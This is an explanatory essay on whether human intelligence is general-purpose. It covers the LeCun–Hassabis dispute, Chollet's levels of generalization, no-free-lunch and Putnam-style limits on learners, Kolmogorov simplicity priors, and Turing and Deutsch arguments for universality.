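# Is human intelligence general purpose, and how could possible intelligences be classified?

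## What "general" means when people argue about human intelligence

Human intelligence is the collection of abilities with which people learn, reason, plan and solve problems. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how specialised it is. People learn chess, surgery and algebra with brains that evolved for none of them, which suggests that the mind is general-purpose, meaning that it can perform or learn a wide range of tasks, including ones that nothing in its past shaped it for. But people also fail at many things that a pocket calculator or a bat does easily. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet describes two opposing views of the mind. In one, which evolutionary psychologists favour, the mind is a collection of special-purpose mechanisms, each of which evolved to solve a problem that human ancestors faced. In the other, which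 runs from Aristotle to Locke, the mind is a blank slate that turns any experience into skill. Chollet thinks both views are probably wrong. Many positions lie between them, and people who argue over these positions disagree partly about what "general" means.

The word "general" set off a public quarrel in December 2025. In an interview on The Information Bottleneck podcast's *EP20* (2025), released on 15 December, the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun said that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying, "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." One of his examples was chess, which humans play badly compared with machines.

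Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around what it is learning, but wrote that brains are still "extremely general". He argued that such a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because the brain is approximately a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer). He added that people invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. LeCun replied that he and Hassabis disagreed largely over vocabulary.

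LeCun had a point, as both he and Hassabis accept that a real brain is finite and favours some tasks over others. In *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*, an earlier discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter had already noted that LeCun expects machines to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which is what most people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hassabis's usage is also untidy, because he separated "general" from "universal" and then defended human generality partly with an argument for universality. The invention of chess is evidence that people can learn and create far outside what they evolved for. The Turing machine argument, if it is sound, supports the much stronger claim that a brain with unlimited resources could learn everything computable.

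People objected to the name before this quarrel. LeCun had called "AGI" a misnomer for the same reason in a Paris talk that the blog Language Log transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*. Chollet had denied that "general" intelligence exists in an essay that Mind Matters (2018) quotes. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further and promises a proof that humans are not general intelligences, although it describes the aim of AI research as a machine that achieves goals in a wide range of environments. People plainly do that, so the denial can be right only if "general" means much more than "wide".

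### Tasks, skill and learning ability

A task is a problem with a standard of success, such as winning a game or predicting the next item in a series. In Chollet's formal definition, a task has an internal state, a rule that produces situations from that state, a rule that scores each response and gives feedback, and a rule that updates the state. In chess, a situation is a position on the board. The learner uses the feedback to write and revise what Chollet calls a skill program, a procedure that turns situations into responses. After training ends, the learner's last program responds to new situations without further help.

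This separates skill from learning ability, which people ordinarily conflate. Skill is what a mind can do now, as measured by the finished program's score, while learning ability is what it could come to do and how fast. Chollet equates intelligence with learning ability, meaning how efficiently a system turns its starting assumptions and experience into skill over some range of tasks, allowing for how far the test situations differ from the training ones. LeCun holds a similar view. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reports him citing a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is what you do when you don't know.

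Skill is weak evidence of learning ability unless we know where the skill came from. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and a person who could learn chess could have learned many other things. A chess program may contain only what its engineers wrote into it. Practice can also produce skill. Chollet imagines a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one in its memory. With enough recorded play, it would master any video game but be no better at anything else.

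People can differ in the same way. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, and she could plan around rush-hour traffic or lay out the streets of another town.

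Every learner starts with priors, which are assumptions it brings to a task before seeing any data. Someone who reads 2, 4, 6 and expects 8 assumes that the series follows a simple rule. Without any assumptions, they would have no reason to expect 8 rather than 7 or 1,000. Chollet takes his list of human priors from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. According to this theory, infants expect objects to hold together and keep existing, and expect some of them to be agents with goals. They also have a sense of small numbers, distance and direction. Priors make some skills easy to acquire and others impossible, but Chollet regards them as the source of people's learning power.

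Claims about breadth also need a task distribution, which is a set of tasks, each weighted by how often it occurs or how much it counts. If a mind scores *s*ᵢ on task *i*, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1, its average performance is Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ. Suppose a woman scores 0.9 at finding her way around town and 0.1 at multiplying ten-digit numbers in her head. Her average is 0.86 if navigation gets 95 per cent of the weight and multiplication gets the rest, but the same abilities average 0.14 if those weights are swapped.

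### Five senses of the word

In its simplest sense, "general" means having a wide range of skills. A farmer who mends engines, keeps accounts, delivers calves and settles quarrels between neighbours has general intelligence in this sense, regardless of what else she could learn.

Breadth of learning is the range of things someone could learn to do. A school-leaver who can do little yet still has it if they could train as a nurse, a plumber or a mathematician. Hassabis's remark about hunter-gatherer brains and the 747 is about this kind of breadth.

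Universality is the ability to perform or learn every task in some unrestricted class, such as everything a computer could compute. The textbook example is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined "universal intelligence" with this kind of scope, over all computable environments.

Some writers instead mean that a single mechanism underlies many abilities, which is a claim about causes and doesn't specify how wide the range of abilities is. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. A variant of its algorithm also broke records in chess and did very well at Atari video games, but it could not fetch milk from the shop. In discussions of humans, this sense often comes up with g, a statistical factor that accounts for the positive correlations between people's scores on different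 mental tests. The essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls g a misnomer, because correlations among human abilities do not show that humans are able in all domains.

Yudkowsky uses "general" comparatively, calling humans general because they are much more so than other animals, chimpanzees in particular. According to Steven Byrnes's *Response to Blake Richards* (2022), he treats "general intelligence" as short for "Significantly More Generally Applicable Intelligence". He and Soares compare humans with the peregrine falcon, which dives through the air at 240 miles an hour but would drown in the sea, and the sperm whale, which dives miles deep but cannot fly. People have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they designed. A mouse can learn its way through a maze, but people learn stranger and more complicated things and combine them better.

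One person can be general in some of these senses and not in others. A chess professional who has done little else since childhood has narrow skills, but she could still learn bookkeeping or Portuguese, so her breadth of learning is large, far larger than a mouse's. Even so, she will learn only a tiny part of what there is to learn in her lifetime, and nobody can tell by watching her whether one mechanism produces both her chess and her Portuguese. An old man with severe amnesia might have the opposite profile, with a lifetime's skills but little ability to learn new ones.

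### Chollet's ladder

Chollet ranks minds and machines by how far they can generalize beyond what they have already encountered. The lowest level is no generalization, as in a program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every position and so never encounters a new one.

Local generalization, or robustness, is the ability to handle new examples of a familiar task. For example, an image classifier trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs can sort photographs it has never seen. Broad generalization, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a family of related tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. Chollet's example is a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which is to go into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalization is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with what the system has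 met before. In 2019 Chollet placed humans at this level, possibly with some other intelligent species. He also allows for a higher level, universality, which would cover any task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe.

For a machine, Chollet also asks whether a situation is new to its engineers, since they can build in the answer. For a person, evolution takes the engineers' place. People pass this stricter test too, because they cope with situations that no human met while the species was evolving.

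Chollet nonetheless calls human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense. He defines "generality" as extreme generalization over the tasks that fit within human experience, and he recognizes that this scope is centered on humans. He argues by analogy with physical fitness that it excludes a great deal. If many people were tested on a sprint, a marathon, a swim and a set of sit-ups, their scores would correlate, and a statistician could extract a physical g factor. Human bodies can also do much that they never evolved for, such as climbing Everest and skydiving. But even a very fit person can't handle every physical task, such as those on the surface of Venus. Chollet holds that human minds likewise adapt surprisingly well but are unfit for most conceivable tasks, including multiplying ten-digit numbers and planning far beyond a few years.

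The analogy shows that correlated scores and a surprising reach are compatible with specialisation. It is a weaker guide to the limits of minds, because the human body is unfit for the deep ocean, yet people have gone there by working out how to build a vessel. Chollet accepts that pooling people and giving them external aids makes them more general, but he thinks the gain is incremental and well short of universality.

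### Is the idea circular?

Two months later, LeCun's side of the quarrel appeared in a paper. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv, 2026) argues that people who call humans general are reasoning in a circle, because they define generality by the tasks humans do or can learn and then treat humans as the model of it. The paper applies this objection both to breadth of skill, meaning the planning, movement and abstract thought of an ordinary educated adult, and to breadth of learning, meaning the ability to specialise in medicine, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues write that we feel general "because we can't perceive our blind spots, not because we lack them."

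The charge is fair against anyone who treats the tasks humans can do as all the tasks there are. It is weaker against the comparative sense, because we can compare how many tasks humans and chimpanzees learn, using tasks neither species evolved for, without assuming that human tasks are the only ones. Goldfeder and colleagues also concede more than their slogan suggests, since they say that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things".

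Goldfeder and colleagues disagree with Chollet on a matter of fact, which no choice of vocabulary will settle. They say human adaptability lies within the range of tasks that people evolved to address. Chollet says it extends far beyond the tasks that guided human evolution, and cites piano-playing and linear algebra.

Their paper also sorts definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They then require a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess. The table applies this scheme to several definitions, including Hassabis's and the one in OpenAI's charter.

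| Definition | Do or learn | Which tasks | Objection from Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Do | Anything computable | Not feasible with finite resources |
| Hassabis: doing nearly any cognitive task that humans can do | Do | Anything humans can do | Not consistent: a human range is not general |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Do | Important human tasks | Not assessable: the list of tasks keeps growing |
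| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills | Learn | Tasks within human experience | Not consistent: "general" in a limited sense is a contradiction |

They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence in place of AGI. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. This avoids testing a system on an endless list of tasks, but it depends on a notion of usefulness that they leave undefined, with economic value and social agreement as candidates. If people decide what is useful, human interests still determine which tasks count.

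This goal is also in some tension with their case for specialists. They insist that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. Byrnes had answered a similar argument from the neuroscientist Blake Richards. Folding proteins and directing traffic may have no expertise in common, Byrnes wrote, but working out how to build a protein-folding system has quite a lot in common with working out how to build a robot traffic guard. His example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who might manage either project given thirty years, a laboratory and the relevant literature. A mind that can build or call on specialists can learn a wide range of things even if no part of it masters them all.

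### A word for a matter of degree

Byrnes also defends the name "AGI" by reading "general" as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", which allows exceptions, rather than as in "a general proof", which a single exception would refute. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that human intelligence is not universal, but that generality comes in degrees and a person has far more of it than the chess computer Deep Blue, which could not even play checkers. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, Scott Alexander defends the related word "intelligence" by comparing it with "strength". Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother doesn't require a pure essence of strength, only a bundle of tests, such as lifting weights, on which Tyson would win. "General" can be read in the same way, as a comparison over many tasks.

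Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are quibbling over semantics. They answer that semantics matter when a word names the goal of a whole field, and that the belief that humans are general has led researchers to aim at copying humans, which is too narrow. That may be good advice about goals, but it doesn't show that "general", a word for a matter of degree, has to mean "everything". As such words are ordinarily used, LeCun's "illusion" is too strong.

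Generality is harder to compare than strength, though. Tyson would beat the grandmother on practically any test of strength, so nobody has to decide which tests count. But humans do not beat bats at echolocation or calculators at long multiplication, so whether one mind is more general than another can depend on which tasks are compared and how much weight each gets. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no way to quantify tasks and environments that would let them formally define "general" as they use it.

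## What mathematics proves about learning every task

If generality depends on which tasks count, we can avoid choosing by counting them all. Several theorems concern learners that face every task in some very large class. The best known is the no-free-lunch theorem, and Goldfeder and colleagues argue that any definition of AGI that claims true generality conflicts with it. Hassabis cited the same theorem, The Decoder reported, when he granted that every finite system has to specialise to some degree. The two sides draw opposite conclusions about human intelligence, so we need to know exactly what the theorem proves.

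### No free lunch

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published versions of the theorem in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain it with bowls of oatmeal. Suppose that a bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, and that these three features settle whether it tastes good. There are then 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind "good" or "bad", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Someone who has tasted six of the eight kinds can discard every rule that gets any of those six wrong. Four rules remain, one for each way of labelling the other two kinds. Suppose the taster guesses that the seventh kind is bad and the eighth good:

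| Remaining rule | Seventh kind | Eighth kind | Share of the guess that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | bad | bad | 50% |
| B | bad | good | 0% |
| C | good | bad | 100% |
| D | good | good | 50% |

Whatever the taster guesses about the last two kinds, one of the four rules makes the guess wholly right, one makes it wholly wrong and two make it half right, so the average error is 50 per cent. This is true even if the first six kinds all tasted bad and the taster sensibly expects the last two to be bad as well. The theorem extends the result to any number of cases. If every possible rule has the same weight, every learner has an expected error of 50 per cent on the yes/no cases it has not yet seen.

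The methods are also equally risky. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also imagine someone who predicts on three successive mornings whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier breakfasts turned out. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one.

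Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Engineers often test methods on held-back data and keep the one that does best. By Wolpert's reasoning, keeping the one that does worst is equally justified. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two scientists who have the same favourite algorithms but choose among them differently. The theorem leaves no reason to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to the other's without some assumption about the world.

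All this depends on giving every rule the same weight, which is a choice of task distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this choice is unjustified and amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the example of someone who has seen a blue sky for a thousand years. If all sequences of sky colours have equal weight, a green sky tomorrow is as likely as a blue one. Anyone who thinks blue is more likely rejects the theorem's assumption of equal weights.

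Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorem to support specialised systems over general ones, but a specialist too averages 50 per cent over all rules with equal weights. A specialist does better only if more of the weight falls on tasks that suit it, and the theorem doesn't limit how many such tasks there can be. They add that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have none for each. That would follow if every task needed its own share, but they acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure.

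*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) quotes another result, from a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, that doesn't use weights. For every learner, there is some task on which it fails and another learner succeeds. In the oatmeal example, whichever labels a learner would give the two untasted kinds, one rule makes both labels wrong. A second learner that always answers with that rule, regardless of the evidence, would be right about every bowl. The second learner might be useless at everything else, so this is a weak kind of defeat. The result rules out a learner that succeeds wherever any other learner would, but it allows one that fails very rarely.

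### LeCun's counting argument

LeCun makes his own argument, which he calls "quasi-mathematical", in an interview clip, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either active or inactive, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different patterns to the brain, a number with 301,030 digits. Learning to recognise something by sight means learning a function that answers yes or no to each pattern. The calculation is the same as in the oatmeal example, but with a million features instead of three, and it gives 2^(2^1,000,000) possible functions. (LeCun puts the number of functions at 2^1,000,000, but that is the number of patterns.) He says that the visual cortex could compute only a tiny fraction of these functions, and concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized".

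Goldfeder and colleagues use the same argument against Hassabis. They write that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible functions.

The arithmetic is correct. A system with *N* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*N* states, so it can store at most 2^*N* different functions. Suppose a brain stores 10^15 bits. It could then hold at most 2^(10^15) functions, which is practically none of the 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. But the same is true of a chess program with 10^9 bits of memory, and of a computer that stored one bit in each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

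The argument therefore refutes universality for every physical system, so it doesn't distinguish a person from a chess program. Both shares are effectively zero, but on these made-up figures the limit for the person is 2^(10^15 − 10^9) times the limit for the program. People who call humans more general than chess programs mean a difference of this kind, which doesn't depend on the size of the whole space.

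LeCun also describes a thought experiment. Suppose that a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and reconnected the fibres in a random order. The brain would receive the same information as before, but signals from neighbouring points in the scene would arrive far apart in the brain. LeCun predicts that the child would never see as well as other people, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours. If he is right, human vision has a built-in prior that nearby points belong together. That is a good reason to call vision specialised, but it is weaker evidence that reasoning is specialised, since people also reason about grammar, debts and prime numbers, which have no layout in space.

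### Why no learner is cleverest

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that even if we ignore rules that have no pattern, no computer program can learn every pattern a computer could generate. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal logic of how far evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam suggested thinking of such a logic as the design for a "learning machine", a computer that extrapolates regularities from data (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026, *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*).

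Suppose that a program sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and guesses each digit before it appears. Someone who can work out each guess in advance can supply the other digit, so that the program is wrong every time. The sequence still follows a definite rule, because a second program could generate it by running the first and reversing its guesses.

A simple machine might guess whichever digit has been more common so far, and guess 0 when there is a tie. It guesses 0 first, so we supply 1. Now 1 is more common, so the machine guesses 1 and we supply 0. That restores the tie, and the cycle repeats. The machine is wrong every time, even though the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a pattern a child could continue.

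We can easily improve the machine by adding a routine that predicts alternating digits. In a construction Belot gives, the new machine follows the old method until it makes a mistake, then follows the added routine until that makes a mistake, and keeps switching. If either method would eventually get a sequence right, the switching eventually stops at a method that works. The new machine can therefore learn everything the old one could and more. But Putnam's procedure also produces a sequence that defeats the new machine, and one that defeats each later improvement, so there is no cleverest learning machine.

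Sterkenburg (2026) states in *Solomonoff Induction* that no predictor can both be computable and eventually learn every computable pattern. A universal predictor does exist if it need not be computable. It averages the forecasts of all computable predictors and gradually shifts weight towards those that have done well. Ray Solomonoff proposed a related method in 1964, but no program can calculate its forecasts exactly. A program can produce approximations that converge on the right value, but in general it cannot calculate how close they are. Mercier and colleagues find a similar conflict when the learner assigns probabilities to statements in a language that includes arithmetic. Even the most promising weakened system they examine gives probabilities that no program can compute.

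Putnam's result also bears on Hassabis's argument that the brain, as an approximate Turing machine, could in theory learn anything computable. For every computable sequence, a universal Turing machine can run some program that predicts it, but no single computable method can find such a program from the data for every sequence, however much time, memory and data it has. So if a computer could simulate a brain, there is a patterned sequence that this brain would never learn to predict unaided. However, the obvious way to construct that sequence involves simulating the entire brain, so nobody is likely to encounter it by accident. Every computer program has a similar limit, and it is little help in judging how broad human learning is.

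Belot goes further than Putnam by asking how common such failures are, again without weighting the tasks. He considers a method that has to get every digit right from some point onwards. After any opening run of digits, only one continuation matches all the method's predictions. There are only as many opening runs as there are whole numbers, so one could in principle number all the sequences that the method eventually gets right. The full set of infinite sequences is too large to number, and in this sense failures vastly outnumber successes for every method.

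Methods also differ in what they can learn. For every method, Belot describes an "evil twin" that always makes the opposite guess, so the two can't both eventually get the same sequence right. If we allow mistakes as long as they become ever rarer, each method succeeds on too many sequences to fit in even an infinite list. Successes are still rare in another sense. If two players take turns adding digits to a sequence, one trying to make it a sequence the method can learn and the other trying to prevent this, the second player can always win.

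These results are weaker as evidence about patterned tasks. When Belot considers only computable methods and computable sequences, successes and failures are equally numerous, and failures are more common only by a special measure of size. He also points out that learning is easy under strong enough assumptions. For example, if we know that every digit comes from tossing the same biased coin, we can estimate the bias from past tosses. In his view, choosing a learning method is making "a bet about what the world is like".

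### Betting on patterns

The usual bet is that the world has patterns. Kolmogorov complexity gives this an exact meaning. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Lattimore and Hutter compare a string of a million 1s, for which "one million ones" is a complete description, with the results of a million coin tosses, which would probably take about a million bits to describe. If *U* is a universal computer and ℓ(*p*) is the length of a program *p* in bits, the complexity of a string *x* is

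C(*x*) = min { ℓ(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* }.

Using a different universal computer changes the complexity of every string by at most some fixed amount.

Very few strings of bits are simple, because there are few short programs to produce them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the standard bound. If we pick a string of *n* bits at random, the probability that some program at least *k* bits shorter produces it is at most 2^(1−*k*). For a saving of 20 bits, that is less than one in 500,000. A yes/no rule is also a string of bits, one for each case, so the same bound applies. Giving all rules equal weight therefore puts nearly all the weight on rules that can't be stated much more briefly than by listing every answer.

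This explains why LeCun's fraction is so small. Nearly all of his 2^(2^1,000,000) functions are patternless, and no mind could learn them from examples. LeCun makes the connection to Kolmogorov complexity himself at the end of the clip. Before that, he gives the example of a gas. A physicist can describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, but knows almost nothing about the motion of each molecule and treats the energy of that motion as heat. LeCun suggests that the molecules may move in a highly structured way that people are not built to perceive. If so, that would be a real human blind spot, since another kind of mind could use the structure. But counting functions gives us no reason to think that such structure exists, or that there is much of it.

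The main reply to the no-free-lunch theorem is that real tasks don't resemble randomly chosen ones. Goldblum and colleagues checked this with bzip2, a common compression program. It compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after they shuffled the data. It compressed a set of speech recordings to 8.36 gigabytes in the original order and 9.69 gigabytes when shuffled. If every possible text collection of the same size as the reviews were equally likely, the probability of getting one that compressed as well would be below 10^−1,292,913,987.

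Lattimore and Hutter ask what a learner could achieve if simpler rules had more weight, much as simpler environments do in Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence. They first prove that some learner would then average less than 50 per cent error, a result they call "extremely weak". Their main theorem concerns a learner that finds the simplest rule consistent with its examples and applies it to all the other cases. If the examples are a small part of a large and easily described set of cases, the learner's error rate is at most about 2*K*/*m*, where *K* is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program for the true rule and *m* is the number of examples. With a rule of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, it would get no more than about 2 per cent of the remaining cases wrong. The theorem does not depend on what the rule is about, so the same learner could do well in medicine,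 grammar or chess wherever the rule was simple enough.

The examples also have to be varied enough. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with the 16 four-digit strings from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label is the first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings, which all begin with 0, will probably settle on the simplest rule that fits, "always 0", and get the other eight wrong. A learner that sees strings chosen by coin toss will very likely find the right rule.

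A greater problem is that no program can carry out this method, because none can find the simplest rule in every case. A real learner needs a workable substitute, and Sterkenburg argues that choosing one brings back the assumptions that the theory seemed to make unnecessary. What counts as simple also depends on the language of description. Switching between two given languages changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed amount, but for a particular string we can choose a language that makes the difference as large as we like. Every predictor also favours rules that are simple in some language. "Prefer simple rules" is therefore empty advice until we specify the language, and Sterkenburg thinks it more useful to ask which assumptions suit which data.

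This is a strong objection to the idea that simplicity is a neutral prior. It is a much weaker objection to the possibility of a broad learner, which needs only one language in which many of the tasks it meets are simple. Whether such a language exists depends on the world, so we can't settle it with mathematics alone.

### One learner for many kinds of data

Goldblum and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on tables of data, such as records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each row into a small image with one pixel for each feature. Image-recognition networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, much like the assumption LeCun attributes to the visual cortex. In these images the arrangement of the pixels meant nothing, as it would for a child with a scrambled optic nerve. The networks still predicted well on rows they had not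 seen, which Goldblum and colleagues attribute almost entirely to a preference for simple solutions.

The experiment shows that a learner with a strong prior for one kind of task can still learn very different tasks. It does not refute LeCun's prediction that the child would see less well than others.

They also tested older language models. GPT-3, from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and this tendency was stronger in its larger versions. A short formula such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, for example, produces 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random settings, were far more likely to produce simple repeating sequences than complicated ones. These results are not evidence of what current systems can do, but the untrained models show that some preference for simplicity comes from a network's design. Sterkenburg, discussing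 a similar 2025 finding by Mingard and colleagues, accepts that it may be significant but interprets it as one particular bias that suits certain data, rather than an approximation to a universal standard of simplicity.

This evidence has two limits. First, people presumably collected the data sets because they expected to find something predictable in them, so the experiments cannot show how much of the world's structure the networks would miss. Second, simplicity in Kolmogorov's sense doesn't depend on how long a program runs. A short program can encrypt a message so well that nobody without the key can find any pattern in the result. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the networks used in modern language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input and so cannot carry out many simple algorithms.

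A learner can also become broader by having many sets of assumptions and testing which one fits. Suppose it chooses among 100 million models by testing each on 20,000 examples that it did not use for training. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that, with a probability above 99 per cent, the chosen model's error on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so a learner can choose from an enormous collection of specialists using relatively few examples. The calculation does not guarantee that any of them will be good at the task.

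Sterkenburg and Grünwald restate the no-free-lunch theorem as the claim that no learner that works from data alone is universal. They point out that many standard algorithms also take a model, and that the same algorithm can be used with different models for different problems. A person who switches assumptions between reading a face and auditing a company's accounts does something similar. That person is still not a universal learner, because whatever leads them to choose one set of assumptions over another is itself a bias.

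Nothing with a finite memory can represent every function, and no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Neither fact sets an upper limit on how many patterned tasks one learner can master. A mind that could learn everything people have ever tried to learn would still fail on almost all of LeCun's functions, and Putnam's procedure would still produce a computable pattern it couldn't learn.

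## Whether human thought is universal in principle

The mathematical limits on memory and learning apply to chess programs as much as to people, so we can't infer from them whether people have limits of their own. People may lack only time, memory and data, as Hassabis thinks. Or there may be ideas that no human could grasp, even with unlimited time and paper. Philosophers call this cognitive closure. A mind is closed to something if, by its nature, it cannot form the concepts needed to understand that thing.

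### A clerk with pencil and paper

In 1936 a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) asked what a person could work out by following fixed rules. He pictured a clerk who writes symbols on squared paper, sees only a few squares at a time and has a limited number of "states of mind". At each step the clerk can change a symbol, look at a nearby square and enter a new state of mind. The symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind determine the next step, so a machine with a paper tape and a table of rules could do the same job.

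Paulson (2022), in *On Turing machines*, points out that Turing was mainly concerned with calculating a single real number to an unlimited number of decimal places. De Mol (2018) explains in *Turing Machines* that computer scientists now use his machines to study the extent and limits of computation in general. A simple Turing machine adds 1 to a binary number, starting from the right-hand digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves one square to the left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. For example, it turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

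Turing also described a universal machine. Its own table of rules never changes, but it can read a coded description of any other machine from its tape and do whatever that machine would do. This suggests an argument that people are universal too:

1. A universal Turing machine can run any program.
2. A person with a pencil, an eraser and unlimited paper can follow the rules of a universal Turing machine.
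3. So, given enough time, that person can carry out any computation.

The argument works because there are universal machines with only a couple of dozen rules, and anyone who can follow the rules for adding 1 could follow those. In his reply to Hassabis on X, LeCun agreed that a properly trained human brain with an infinite supply of pens and paper is clearly Turing complete, meaning it can compute anything a Turing machine can. But he objected that it would be horribly inefficient on most problems. He compared it to a two-layer neural network, which can in theory approximate any function but would need an impractical number of units for almost every interesting one.

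Someone who carried out one step of a computation every second, day and night for eighty years, would complete about 2.5 billion steps, roughly what one core of a laptop processor does in a second. This inefficiency also explains why people are bad at chess. According to The Decoder, LeCun blames their slow search through possible moves and their lack of memory. With a chess engine's program, unlimited paper and many thousands of years for each move, a person could play exactly as well as the engine. Chess is therefore good evidence that human abilities are limited in practice, but not evidence against universality in principle.

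In this argument, most of the memory is on the clerk's paper. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, objects that a truly universal machine has infinite memory and humans do not, so there was never a jump to universality "because there is no jump to infinity". Brains do have finite memory, but so does every computer ever built. People call a laptop universal because they could keep adding storage to it, and they can likewise keep giving a clerk more paper.

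A more serious problem is that universality in this sense requires very little. The clerk only needs to follow a short list of rules without making mistakes, and a machine made of Lego could do that. By this standard, people are equivalent to the simplest programmable computers, so their universality can't explain how they came to invent calculus.

It also doesn't show that people can learn or understand everything. A woman who has never heard of chess could work through a chess engine's program by hand. She would produce excellent moves, but only because somebody else had written the program, and she might not realise she was playing a game. Running a program is different from discovering one from examples, and Putnam's result is about discovering one.

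In 1980, the philosopher John Searle used a thought experiment called the Chinese room to distinguish following rules from understanding. A man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols. Some of Searle's critics reply that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, but they generally agree that the man doesn't. Similarly, a person might be able to carry out every computation in an alien's brain without understanding anything the alien understands.

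### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, makes the stronger claim that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be understood. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he argues that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising them. A review in Physics Today describes the theme of his 2011 book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, as the unlimited problem-solving ability of reason.

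Deutsch supports this with other systems that made what he calls a jump to universality. Fourmilab's review of the book explains several. Picture-writing needs a new sign for each new word, but an alphabet can spell words that nobody has spoken yet. Positional decimal notation can express any whole number with the same ten digits. The genetic code can specify organisms as different as yeast and humans. In each case a system with a limited range became unlimited, and Deutsch thinks the human mind did the same after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

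The examples show that such jumps are possible, but also that a system with an unlimited range can still leave things out. An alphabet that can spell every word made from the sounds it has letters for still can't spell a word with a click in it unless somebody adds a letter for the click. Similarly, a mind might combine its basic concepts in endless ways and still miss any thought that required a different basic concept. Mathematicians can prove that a system of numerals leaves out no whole number, because they can say in advance what all the whole numbers are. Nobody can say in advance what all the possible explanations are, so nobody can prove in the same way that human thought leaves none out.

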